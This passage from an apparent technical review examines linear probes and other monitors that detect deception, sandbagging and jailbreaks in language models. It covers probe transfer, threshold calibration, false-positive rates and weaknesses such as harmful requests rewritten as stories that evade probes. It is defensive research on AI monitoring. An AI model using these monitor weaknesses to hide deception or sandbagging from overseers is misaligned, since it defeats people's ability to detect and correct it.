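On-policy data were therefore not enough. The published results don't include a matched detector trained on off-policy lies, so they don't show how much the source of the text matters. They also don't settle the question for probes, which read activations that a model may be unable to report on.

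Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations. The model may not know why it gave an answer, as when it follows the star and then invents a reason. Smith and colleagues had already raised the other two. Some lies may be reflexes, and playing a role may change what the model believes. If a role does change its beliefs, the label is wrong and teaches the detector to spot a change of context. Labelling errors could be the main problem only if they follow a pattern within each setting, which a detector can learn. If the errors were mostly random, the detectors couldn't have predicted the same kind of labels so well on familiar lie types.

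### When one direction fits every dataset

A probe's failure to transfer doesn't prove that the model has no general representation of lying. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained a separate probe on Llama 3.3 70B for each of five kinds of true and false statements: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Each probe worked well on the other four kinds, but the probes' AUROC was only about 0.55 on two other datasets. In one, the model abandons its answer to a science question to agree with a user who claims expertise. In the other, a prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, and a true statement counts as a lie because the user expects a false one.

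A single linear probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each one, so there is a direction that works for all of them, even though training on one dataset doesn't find it.

That direction need not represent honesty. A perfect detector of false statements would have an AUROC of 0 on the dishonest-persona dataset, because the labels there are reversed. The joint probe therefore can't be detecting truth alone, but it could be detecting whether a statement fits the prompt, which would match the labels on both the ordinary statements and the persona data. The joint probe was tested only on new examples from its training datasets. Leaving a whole dataset out of training and testing on it would show whether the probe had learned something general or a compromise between shortcuts specific to each dataset.

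Ying and colleagues also found that they could predict transfer almost perfectly from the directions of two probes, using

cos_Σ(w₁, w₂) = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

where w₁ comes from the old dataset, w₂ from the new one, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the new activations. This measure explained 98% of the variation in AUROC between pairs of datasets, against 56% for the ordinary cosine. It is simply the correlation between the two probes' scores on the new data. Since the second probe is nearly perfect there, a probe whose scores correlate with it will also do well. The formula thus describes how far two probes agree, whether they agree about lying or about a shortcut, and a team can't compute it without labels for the new dataset.

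### Changes of writing style

A narrower transfer test keeps the task but changes the style. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) describes probes for four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The training data were factual questions with system prompts telling the model to answer honestly or falsely. Every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on new examples in the same neutral style.

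The test then used eight other styles, including pirate talk, Shakespearean English, slang and sarcasm. The average AUROC fell to 0.759 on the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.485 on the largest. New probes trained on the neutral examples and four of the styles scored 0.979 and 0.983 on the other four.

| Average AUROC | 4 billion parameters | 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on neutral text, tested on eight styles | 0.759 | 0.485 |
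| Trained on neutral text and four styles, tested on the other four | 0.979 | 0.983 |

The recovery rules out the possibility that the probes failed because the model represented the target in an unrelated way in each style. If it had, training on pirate talk would not have helped with sarcasm. The activations contained a usable signal, but the narrow training data had led the first probes to rely on something less stable.

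More styles can make a probe more robust without changing what it detects. The signal may still be the instruction to lie, which was present in every style. In 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model may have answered correctly despite the instruction. If so, a perfect lie detector would give those answers the same scores as honest ones, and its AUROC against the labels would be only 0.80 to 0.86. A probe that reaches 0.998 would have to be separating the two instructions even when the model doesn't lie.

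### Uncertainty as a rival explanation

Another possibility is that deception probes measure uncertainty. A model told to give a wrong answer has many to choose from, so it may be less sure what to write next. The usual measure is the entropy of the model's predictions,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th possible next token. Entropy is zero when the model is certain and largest when all tokens are equally likely.

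In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, the entropy estimates come from the logit lens, a method that converts the activations at an intermediate layer into next-token probabilities. The strongest correlation between entropy and a probe's scores was 0.454. The next step was to remove from each score the part that entropy predicts:

residual = s − (α + βH)

Here α and β are the constants that best predict the score s from the entropy H. If a probe measured only entropy, its residuals would be noise and their AUROC would fall to about 0.5. The largest change in AUROC was 0.004.

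This is good evidence against the simplest version of the explanation, that a probe only measures entropy. Entropy could still contribute, because a small drop in an AUROC near 1 can reflect a sizeable loss of separation between the classes. If the scores are normally distributed, a fall from 0.998 to 0.994 means that the gap between the classes has shrunk from 4.1 to 3.6 standard deviations, or by about an eighth.

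The result also does not rule out other kinds of uncertainty. A model can give its next token a high probability while being uncertain about the facts, or split probability between two wordings of the same answer. Novelty is also distinct from next-token uncertainty, since an elaborate role-play may be very different from ordinary inputs and still make the next token easy to predict.

### One probe or many

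If a model represents different kinds of lies differently, a separate probe for each kind might work better than a single probe. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues tried this on Gemma 2 9B in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. They took 16 types of deception from a published taxonomy, including bluffs, white lies, evasion and concealment, and wrote a pair of opposing instructions for each. For concealment, they instructed the model either to be open about the basis for its claims or to hide it. They trained each probe to distinguish the two instructions in its pair, using the model's activations on the same factual statements under both.

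On ten datasets of the model's own responses, a probe trained on a generic honest/dishonest pair had a mean AUROC of 0.689. Choosing the best of the 16 targeted probes separately for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797. The gain was largest where the generic probe tended to rate honest responses as more dishonest than dishonest ones. On MASK benchmark questions about well-known facts, the generic probe scored 0.374, while a probe trained on giving convenient answers under pressure scored 0.697. On the Convincing Game, the generic probe scored 0.984 and the best targeted probe scored 0.985.

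The 16 probes detect fewer than 16 separate signals. Six, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, gave scores that correlated at 0.84 or more. Only the probe for counterfeit evidence gave scores distinct from those of every other probe.

In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, a probe trained on uninstructed deception by Llama 3.1 70B had an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed deception, and the best probe trained on instructed deception scored 0.918 on uninstructed deception. But a classifier trained on instructed examples to identify the type of deception recognised only 16% of uninstructed fabrications and 39% of uninstructed omissions. The two settings thus seem to share a broad signal but not the finer distinctions between types of deception.

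Even that conclusion is tentative, because both datasets had the same layout. A system prompt stated a fact, a user asked about it, and the deceptive answer contradicted or omitted it. A detector of mismatches between prompt and answer would therefore work on either dataset after being trained on the other.

Training on a mix of types does not reliably fix this either. Moustafa and colleagues compared training on fabrication, omission, exaggeration and all three together, and the mixture was never the best choice on average or on any single dataset.

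Running many probes also produces more false positives. If 16 independent probes each flag 1% of harmless inputs, together they flag about 15%. To keep the total at 1%, each probe could flag only about 0.06%, and the stricter thresholds would lower every probe's recall. A team that knows which kinds of deception it is worried about can avoid much of this problem by running only the matching probes.

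### Choosing a probe on the test results

The gain of 0.108 depends on knowing which probe did best on each test dataset, and people running a deployed monitor won't know that. Natarajan and colleagues call it an oracle result. When they picked a single probe using a small validation sample, the gain was 0.032. That sample came from three of the ten datasets, so even this gain wasn't measured on entirely new data.

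Chance can produce part of such a gain. One of the ten datasets has 27 honest and 27 deceptive responses. On a dataset of that size, a useless probe's AUROC has a standard error of about 0.08, and the best of 16 independent useless probes would typically score about 0.64. The effect is smaller when the probes are correlated or the dataset is larger.

Natarajan and colleagues tested whether the top probe ranked first by luck. They chose the best probe on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half. It ranked first again 45% of the time, against 6% by chance, so the differences between probes are mostly real. However, both halves come from the same source and share its confounders. A probe that detects the format of one sandbagging test will rank first on both halves and may fail on another test.

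In their better test, they generated a new dataset for each type of deception, so they knew in advance which probe should match it. The matching probe was among the top three in 8 of 16 cases, compared with about 3 expected by chance, and it beat the generic probe in 12. But the deceptive responses came from prompts asking for that type of deception, so the probes could have succeeded by recognising a reworded instruction.

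The same problem arises when researchers choose parts of the activation instead of whole probes. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) describes probes trained on role-play with Llama 3.1 8B and tested on two insider-trading datasets and one sandbagging dataset. Yoo and Skapars reduced the activations to 100 principal components, the directions along which the training data varied most. They started with none of these components and repeatedly added the one that most improved AUROC on labelled test-domain examples, while still fitting the probe's weights on role-play.

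| Probe trained on role-play | Reporting insider trading | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All of the activation | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen with test-domain labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |

About 8 to 15 components were enough to nearly match a probe trained directly on the new domain. Yoo and Skapars treat this result as an upper bound because it relies on labels from that domain. They scored each choice of components on held-out examples, which guards against chance results but not against shortcuts in the new dataset. Choosing 14 components takes more than 1,300 comparisons, and each one favours components whose role-play weights happen to suit that dataset.

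The sets of components chosen for the three datasets show little sign of a common core. Only five components appear in more than one set, and random sets of the same sizes would share about four. The sets for the two insider-trading datasets have no components in common, although both datasets involve the same kind of trader hiding the same kind of act. Some components may be interchangeable, in which case counting shared components would understate how similar the sets are.

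The language model's choice is a fairer test because the model used no data from the new domains. GPT-5 mini described each component using the role-play examples at its two extremes, then rated how likely the component was to help elsewhere. The 19 components it chose closed 78% of the gap to the upper bound on reporting insider trading, but only 25% on sandbagging. Several of them contrast denials with detailed answers. Denial is likely to accompany lying in both role-play and insider trading, so the improvement may come from this shared confounder. Examples of traders who truthfully deny wrongdoing would test this.

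A team can measure transfer without this inflation by making every choice on some datasets and testing on another that it didn't use for those choices. With ten datasets, it would choose the probe, layer and components on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until each has been left out once. A team with targeted probes also has to write down which probe goes with which threat before it sees any scores.

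## Setting alarm thresholds on ordinary and unusual traffic

A monitor's reported false-positive rate depends on the harmless examples used to set its threshold. A team usually picks a target rate α, such as 1%, scores a calibration set of harmless examples, and sets the threshold τ so that a fraction α of them score above it. The 1% rate holds for traffic that resembles the calibration set, but may not hold for other traffic. A result such as "95% recall at 1% false positives" therefore compares misbehaviour with one kind of harmless text. If that text is ordinary and the misbehaving examples are unusual enough, a monitor that detects only unusual inputs can get the same result.

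### Apollo Research's deception probes

The best-known result of this kind comes from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B using two kinds of data. For the RepE probe from the persona tests, they used factual statements paired with instructions to be honest or deceptive, cutting the last five words from each statement and taking the activations at the last five remaining tokens. For the Roleplay probe, they used responses to simple role-play scenarios.

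"Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes" tested probes on longer role-plays, on a simulated trader who hides insider trading, and on deliberate underperformance in safety evaluations. The AUROC for separating deceptive from honest responses ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1% of chat responses unrelated to deception, the probes caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. GPT-4o did about as well by reading the transcripts, although the researchers had put more work into the probes. The paper concludes that probes are promising but not yet good enough for a robust defence.

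The AUROCs compare deceptive responses with honest ones from the same datasets, so if both groups shared an unusual scenario, detecting that scenario would not be enough to produce these scores. The recall figures use Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and answers, as the harmless examples. This comparison is easy because an ordinary Alpaca answer involves no trader, secret or pressure to lie, and a monitor could use any of these differences to tell the two groups apart.

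Using chat has a practical advantage because matched honest examples are scarce. The released datasets contain 84 honest role-play responses and 80 honest insider-trading responses. One false alarm among 80 responses is a rate of 1.25%, so a team could not use them to set a threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that their probe fired far less on Alpaca than on honest responses in their tests, and suggested that the probe might partly detect text about deception. It sometimes fired when the model honestly confessed to an earlier deception, and sometimes on other honest responses for no obvious reason. Gupta and colleagues later got false alarms from sarcasm and recited lines, which is consistent with that suggestion.

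An invented example shows how much the choice of traffic used to set the threshold could matter. Suppose the scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and means of 0 for ordinary chat, 1.5 for honest responses in a deception scenario and 4 for deceptive responses. The AUROC between honest and deceptive responses is 0.96. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the chat and catches 95% of the deceptive responses. Both the AUROC and the recall match the lower ends of their published ranges, but the same threshold flags 20% of the honest responses. Raising it to 3.83 would cut that to 1%, but recall would fall to 57%. Other distributions would match the published ranges with far fewer false alarms, so readers also need the false-positive rate on the matched honest responses.

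### Calibrating on tokens instead of responses

In AISI's 2026 lie-detection study, Cooney and colleagues replicated these probes, but they could reproduce the published recall only by setting the threshold as the released code does, which appears to differ from the method in the original paper. According to that paper, a response's score is the average over its tokens, and 1% of chat responses should score above the threshold. The code instead pooled the tokens from all the chat responses and took the 99th percentile of their individual scores. When they followed the paper's method, recall on the role-play dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%. The correction doesn't affect the AUROCs.

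Recall fell because the corrected threshold was higher. This is surprising because single tokens vary more than averages, so pooling them would normally give the higher threshold. One possible explanation is that long responses dominate the pool. Suppose 97 chat responses have 200 tokens each, all scoring close to 0, and three have five tokens each, all scoring 3. The three short responses supply less than 0.1% of the tokens, so the 99th percentile of the token scores is close to 0. But they make up 3% of the responses, so a threshold that flags no more than 1% of responses has to be at least 3.

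The difference in recall can be used to roughly estimate how many false alarms the original threshold allowed. If the chat and deceptive scores were normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold that caught 96% of the deception rather than 73.2% would have flagged about 12% of the chat responses instead of 1%. The true figure could be quite different, because the extreme scores that determine a 1% threshold often don't follow a normal distribution. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that the threshold was unstable and that small changes, such as reading a different layer, could greatly change recall.

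A similar confusion of units can arise with agents. *AgentDecept* reports recall over whole runs but sets its thresholds on individual neutral turns. If one flagged turn were enough to flag a run, and turns were independent, a 2% false-positive rate per turn would lead to false alarms on about 45% of harmless 30-turn runs.

### From curated prompts to real users

A correctly computed threshold can still fail when the traffic changes. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested five jailbreak detectors on four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using 12 families of attack. Four of the detectors use a model's internals, one of them a linear probe, and the fifth measures the perplexity of the text. They set each threshold to flag 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then applied it to harmless prompts from ToxicChat and WildChat,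 which contain messages real users sent to chatbots.

The table gives the linear probe's results. The last two columns show the average share of attacks the probe caught with the Dolly threshold and with a new threshold set to flag 5% of ToxicChat prompts.

| Model | False positives on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | False positives on WildChat, Dolly threshold | Recall, Dolly threshold | Recall, ToxicChat threshold |
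|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 19.8% | 23.2% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.4% | 17.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 16.6% | 25.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna 7B | 16.4% | 15.2% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

With the threshold set on Dolly, the probe flagged two to five times as many real users' prompts as intended. Setting the threshold on real users' prompts corrected this, but recall fell by 20 to 36 percentage points. A team that had measured recall and false positives only with Dolly would have overestimated the probe's recall at a 5% false-positive rate on real traffic.

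The other detectors had similar problems. MTK, which tracks how close a prompt's activations are to those of harmless and harmful examples at successive layers, flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of ToxicChat prompts. The false-positive rate on WildChat exceeded 5% in 19 of the 20 combinations of five detectors and four models. In the other combination, the detector caught only 4% of the attacks.

The small calibration set doesn't explain these results. With 200 prompts, chance could plausibly raise a nominal 5% rate to about 9%, but most of the rates were higher. Thresholds that Tehabsim and colleagues set for MTK on equally small samples of ToxicChat also produced fewer false positives than the Dolly threshold did.

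A better explanation for the probe and MTK is that Dolly's prompts were too similar to the data used to build them. Dolly had supplied some of the harmless examples for both detectors, and its prompts scored lower than real users' prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues removed prompts that appeared in both the training and calibration sets, but the remaining ones still came from the same source. Calibration examples should therefore come from sources not used in training.

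These results are consistent with a response to novelty, since real users' prompts probably resembled the training data less than Dolly prompts did. But the two sets of prompts also differ in topic and tone, and the study did not measure their distance from a reference distribution. Some of the WildChat alarms may have been correct, because an automated process labelled those prompts harmless and may have missed some harmful ones. Removing the prompts with explicit jailbreak wording made little difference.

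At a stricter false-positive rate of 1%, with thresholds set on real users' prompts, the linear probe caught an average of only 19% to 42% of attacks, although its average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.95. For some attacks, a small change in the threshold greatly changed the detection rate. On Llama 2, MTK caught 11% of the attacks that add an optimised string of text to a harmful request when the false-positive rate was 5.4%, and all of them when it was 7.6%. These attacks had almost identical scores, just below those of the highest-scoring harmless prompts.

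### How many alarms are real

The share of alarms that are real, known as precision, depends on how common misbehaviour is. If π is the share of inputs that are misbehaving, R is recall and F is the false-positive rate, then

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Suppose one conversation in 10,000 involves misbehaviour, and the monitor has 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. Out of a million conversations, 100 involve misbehaviour and the monitor flags 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, about 0.9%, are correct.

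Better recall would barely help, since even perfect recall would raise precision only to 1.0%. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to be about one in 10,500. A team would need tens of thousands of harmless examples to measure a rate that low. The monitor could still be useful as a first filter, reducing a million conversations to about 10,000 for a slower, more accurate check. An alarm alone would be a poor reason to suspend a user or stop an agent.

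The harmless examples affect precision as much as they affect the false-positive rate. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested detectors that read logs of an agent's tool calls instead of its activations. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, but if 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for every correct one.

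That figure applies if 27% of harmless sessions are "hard negatives", which are difficult to distinguish from attacks. The detector flagged 38.7% of these and 11.8% of the other harmless sessions. At the same threshold and attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if none of the harmless sessions were hard negatives and 3.9% if all of them were.

### Reporting false positives for each kind of harmless input

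A monitor can have a low overall false-positive rate and still have a high rate for a small group of users. Suppose 5% of harmless traffic is unusual and the monitor flags 20% of it, while it flags 1% of the rest. Out of a million harmless inputs, 50,000 are unusual and produce 10,000 false alarms. The other 950,000 produce 9,500. About half of all false alarms come from 5% of the harmless traffic. The overall false-positive rate is 1.95%, almost twice the 1% that the team would have measured on ordinary inputs.

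Recalibrating on a representative mix of harmless traffic fixes the overall false-alarm rate but can worsen the imbalance between ordinary and unusual inputs. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, suppose honest responses in deception scenarios make up 5% of harmless traffic. Raising the threshold from 2.33 to 2.65 then brings the overall rate back to 1%. At that threshold, the monitor flags 0.4% of ordinary inputs and 12.5% of unusual ones, so the unusual inputs account for 62% of the false alarms.

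A validation report should therefore give a separate false-positive rate for each kind of unusual but harmless input that the monitor is likely to receive. The study of Gemini probes by Kramár and colleagues is a good example. The table gives false-positive rates for two of their probes for detecting cyberattack requests, both trained without long prompts.

| Harmless input | Probe selected for further tests | Alternative probe |
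|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 1.12% |
| Ordinary coding requests with whole repositories attached | 1.23% | 82.14% |
| Short security questions that resemble attacks | 6.71% | 6.04% |
| Longer security conversations that resemble attacks | 11.48% | 9.84% |

The two probes perform similarly on short prompts and security conversations. On the long prompts, which average more than 900,000 tokens, the alternative raises so many false alarms that it would be unusable for anyone who works with large amounts of code. It adds up the highest token scores, so a longer prompt probably gives it more chances to raise a false alarm. A low false-alarm rate on long prompts isn't enough to make a probe useful, because the averaging probe that flagged only 0.5% of the harmless ones also missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts.

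False alarms are more frequent on security questions partly because of how Kramár and colleagues chose to set the thresholds. They gave false alarms on ordinary prompts 25 times the weight of false alarms on harmless requests that resemble attacks. Reporting the rates separately lets security professionals, who send more of these requests than most people do, see how this choice affects them.

Even when thresholds are calibrated on real conversations, ordinary and unusual traffic still need separate flag rates. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* compared a probe with separate language-model classifiers, all set to flag 0.1% of WildChat. The probe still flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did. In a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% of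 queries. The rates for chemists or biologists could be much higher than these overall rates.

With separate rates, a team can estimate the overall false-positive rate for its own traffic:

F = Σ qₖFₖ

Here qₖ is the share of harmless traffic in group k, and Fₖ is that group's false-positive rate. If all harmless traffic consists of ordinary short prompts and short security questions, the selected Gemini probe has an overall false-positive rate of about 0.8% when security questions make up 1% of that traffic. At a security firm where they make up 40%, the rate is 3.1%.

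Each group needs enough examples to estimate its false-positive rate precisely. If a monitor flags none of 50 harmless role-plays, the 95% upper limit on its false-positive rate is still almost 6%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 harmless role-plays with none flagged.

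## Monitors for jailbreaks and harmful requests

A jailbreak is a harmful request with wrapping meant to stop the model from refusing, such as a story or a claim of authority. A monitor trained on jailbreaks could respond to the request, to the wrapping, or to signs that the model is about to comply. Ordinary training data can't separate these possibilities when most of the harmful requests are wrapped and the harmless ones are plain.

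### The request, the wrapping and the model's compliance

The four-cell layout that separates misbehaviour from novelty also separates the request from the wrapping.

| | Plain wording | Unusual wrapping |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | How to protect an online account | A film scene in which a character explains how to protect an account |
| Harmful request | How to break into someone's account | A film scene in which a character explains how to break into an account |

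Wrapped harmless requests expose the false alarms of a monitor that detects only the wrapping, and plain harmful requests expose what it misses.

Testing whether a monitor detects compliance requires another comparison. A model may refuse a jailbreak on one attempt and comply on the next, so researchers can keep the request and jailbreak wording fixed, sample several responses, and compare the activations during refusals with those during compliant responses. A monitor that uses only activations from the prompt gives every attempt the same score, so it can at best estimate how likely the model is to comply.

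### Probes trained on two datasets

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *False Sense of Security* that probes for harmful requests learn superficial patterns instead of harmfulness. They withdrew an early version in November 2025 because of errors in the experimental procedure. The figures here come from the version they posted a month later.

In one experiment, probes were trained on harmless prompts from Alpaca and harmful ones from BeaverTailsEval, then tested on AdvBench, a different collection of harmful requests.

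| Model | First layer, training datasets | First layer, AdvBench | Last layer, training datasets | Last layer, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 94.2% | 24.0% | 99.6% | 34.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.9% | 23.3% | 99.5% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 97.1% | 32.5% | 99.6% | 43.4% |

Every AdvBench prompt is harmful, so accuracy on this dataset equals recall, and the probes missed more than half of the requests. Probes on the middle layers did little better, with recall of 32% to 46%. These figures depend on the classification threshold, so they don't show how well the probes would rank AdvBench prompts above harmless ones.

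The first-layer results suggest that the training task was too easy. A model has done very little processing by that point, yet the probes already classified 94% to 98% of prompts from the training datasets correctly. Wang and colleagues also found that a simple classifier that counts short word sequences performed about as well as the probes. The probes may have relied partly on sentence form. Alpaca and AdvBench consist mostly of commands, while BeaverTailsEval consists mostly of questions, so a probe that learned to flag questions would miss most of AdvBench.

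To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers had a language model replace the dangerous words in harmful prompts with harmless words that look or sound similar, such as "book" for "bomb", while keeping the sentence structure. On Gemma, the probes classified only 23% to 30% of these cleaned prompts correctly, wrongly flagging the rest. After a further rewrite changed the way the prompts gave instructions, accuracy recovered to 82.7% with a linear classifier and 90.2% with a small neural network.

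Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes relied on trigger words and on "instructional patterns", or typical ways of phrasing a request. The probes also flagged roughly 40% to 80% of the prompts in XSTest, which contains harmless questions with alarming words. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) reports a similar weakness in models fine-tuned to resist prompt injection. Inserting a single token common in attacks raised their false refusals by up to 50%.

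The cleaned prompts are good evidence that the probes did not need dangerous words to flag a prompt, but they don't show what the probes used instead. Some replacements produce nonsense, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money", an example from the researchers' own instructions. A probe might flag such a prompt because it is odd, or because the model interprets the substitute as the original phrase. The second rewrite may have removed the oddness along with the phrasing, so the recovery doesn't show which explanation is right. A useful control would make the same kind of substitution in harmless commands, such as changing "bake a cake" to "bake a cape". If the probes flagged those too, they would be responding to odd wording.

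The models themselves could recognise harm: when asked directly whether prompts were safe, they were right on 96.5% to 100% of prompts from each of four datasets, including AdvBench. Wang and colleagues blame probing as a method, because results were similar across different layers, different classifiers, and models with and without safety training. However, none of these changes alters the training data. Each probe learned from one harmless dataset and one harmful dataset, with at most 500 prompts from each, so any consistent difference between the two sources predicted the label perfectly. The experiments show that such narrow data are not enough to train a probe to detect harmful requests, but they don't show that probes can't detect them when trained on broader data.

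### Training on many datasets

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained linear probes on about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, leaving out one dataset at a time for testing. When AdvBench was left out, the probe on Llama 3.1 8B's last layer flagged 90.8% of its prompts, compared with 41.7% for Wang and colleagues' probe on the same model and layer. The comparison suggests that narrow training data caused much of the earlier failure, although the other datasets may contain requests much like AdvBench's and the two studies differ in other ways.

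Varied data did not make the probes reliable, though. Recall on the datasets that contain only attacks ranged from 42.8% on HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, to 98.9% on a set of prompt injections. The overall AUROC was 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets and 0.912 when the test dataset was new. Across four models, this gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. Part of the gap may come from pooling the scores of separately trained probes, because the pooled AUROC falls if one probe generally gives higher scores than another, even when each ranks its own prompts well.

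A classifier could also identify a prompt's source dataset from the activations with 89.1% accuracy. Fomin removed the 16 directions that best identified the dataset, hoping to leave only the signal for attacks, but average accuracy on new datasets fell by 1.75 points. Removing random directions changed it by only 0.02. The effect of removing the dataset directions ranged from a gain of 21 points on one dataset to a loss of 34 on another, so these directions seem to overlap with those that identify an attack. Seven standard remedies, including this one, changed average accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. Fomin doesn't claim that these dataset cues cause the whole gap, because removing 14 features that depended on particular datasets barely changed the AUROC.

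Models recognise harm well when asked, so another option is to ask the model to classify the message before applying the probe. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, add an instruction to classify the user's message and read the activation at the end of that instruction. On datasets left out of training, this raised the average AUROC by 3.8 points on a Llama model, 3.2 on a Gemma model and 0.6 on a Qwen model whose score was already near the maximum. An instruction that named the classes only "A" and "B" raised it by 3.6, 2.7 and 1.2 points. The improvement therefore came mostly from asking for a classification, whatever the criterion, and David and Fomin do not claim that the probe detects harmfulness.

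### Gemini's probes on long prompts, conversations and jailbreaks

Google DeepMind's study of probes for Gemini is a harder test of varied training data. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on short cyberattack requests, attacks that develop over several conversation turns, ordinary traffic, and harmless security questions that resemble attacks. The tests also included long prompts and jailbreaks, which were not in the training data for most of the probes. The table gives the share of attacks each detector missed.

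| Attack | Averaging linear probe | Attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short request | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Request inside a very long prompt | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attack over several turns | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Request in a known jailbreak | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Request rewritten as a story | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

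The averaging probe misses harmful requests in long prompts because harmless tokens dilute the score. If a harmful request has 100 tokens with an average score of 9, and it is attached to 900,000 tokens of harmless code with an average score of −1, the whole prompt scores about −1, the same as the code alone. The attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others, but so many tokens with small weights can still outweigh the request. The selected probe takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest result, so harmless text elsewhere can't lower the score.

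Training on more varied data also solved the length problem. An attention probe trained on long prompts missed only 1.3% of the attacks, but its training cost 22 times as much. The new design did nearly as well when trained only on short prompts. On conversations, however, the selected probe missed about a quarter of the attacks, even though it had been trained on conversations of this kind. Including a type of input in the training data therefore doesn't guarantee that a probe will handle that type well.

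The jailbreak results are harder to interpret. Kramár and colleagues made the jailbreaks by adding known wrappings to the short requests in the first row. The selected probe missed 8.6% of the plain requests but only 2.4% of the wrapped ones, so the wrapping made attacks easier to detect. The probe may respond to the wrapping, or the extra text may create more windows in which a high score can occur. The harmless test prompts include security questions and long coding tasks, but no harmless requests in the same wrappings. Adding those would show whether the wrapping alone can cause a false alarm.

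The stories had the opposite effect. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite the same kind of request as a fluent narrative and checked that the rewritten prompts still produced harmful answers. The selected probe missed 42.5% of these prompts. The probe may depend partly on conspicuous wrapping around a request, which the stories lack, or the narrative may weaken the signal from the request.

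When the probe classified the clear cases and passed about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the overall error was lower than with either detector alone, although the error bars were wide.

### Using the framing as the signal

Some researchers deliberately look for unusual framing. *Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani et al., 2026) studies attackers who keep the same harmful goal and change its framing until the model complies. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to combine harmful and harmless goals with many framings, so their dataset includes harmless requests framed as elaborate fiction, such as a film script about protecting creative work from piracy.

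They then trained a small network to convert each activation into two vectors, one for the goal and one for the framing. Prompts with the same goal should get similar goal vectors even if their framings differ, and prompts with the same framing should get similar framing vectors. Their detector, FrameShield, uses only the framing vector, with about 1,200 harmless prompts as its reference distribution. It rescales the vectors much as the Mahalanobis distance does, ignores the directions that account for 80% of the variation among harmless framings, and measures how far a new prompt extends in the remaining directions. It flags prompts beyond the 95th percentile.

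On eight models, the version that reads the layer that best separates labelled examples was 74% to 94% accurate, compared with 59% to 75% for an earlier detector, JBShield. But if harmless and harmful goals had exactly the same framings, a detector that used framing alone would be only 50% accurate on a balanced test. So either the framings differed between the two kinds of goal, or the framing vector still contained information about the goal.

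FrameShield may work partly by detecting harmful goals. On Llama 3 8B, framing accounted for 22% of the variation in the framing vectors and the goal for 18%. Farzam and colleagues allow some overlap between the two on purpose, because not every goal makes sense in every framing. To test whether FrameShield detects goals, a team could keep a framing word for word, change only the goal, and see whether the score changes. If it doesn't, FrameShield will treat a novelist's innocent request the same as a harmful request from an attacker posing as a novelist.

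Accuracy can also hide many false alarms. The version of FrameShield that reads the last layer was 58% accurate on Llama 2 7B, with an F1 score, which combines recall and precision, of 0.70. If half the test prompts were harmless, these figures imply that it flagged about 98% of the harmful prompts and 82% of the harmless ones.

### Attacks from an unfamiliar source

An alarm for novelty can also tell a team that attackers have changed their methods. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, test whether a series of attack prompts could have come from any known source, meaning a particular attack method used on a particular model. They measure a new prompt's Mahalanobis distance from each source and compare it with the distances of n held-out prompts from that source. For source k,

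pₖ = (1 + number of held-out prompts at least as far away) / (n + 1)

If 4 of 99 held-out prompts are at least as far away as the new one, pₖ is 0.05, so the prompt would be unusual for that source. This is a conformal method, which judges a score by its rank among held-out examples and doesn't assume that the scores are normally distributed.

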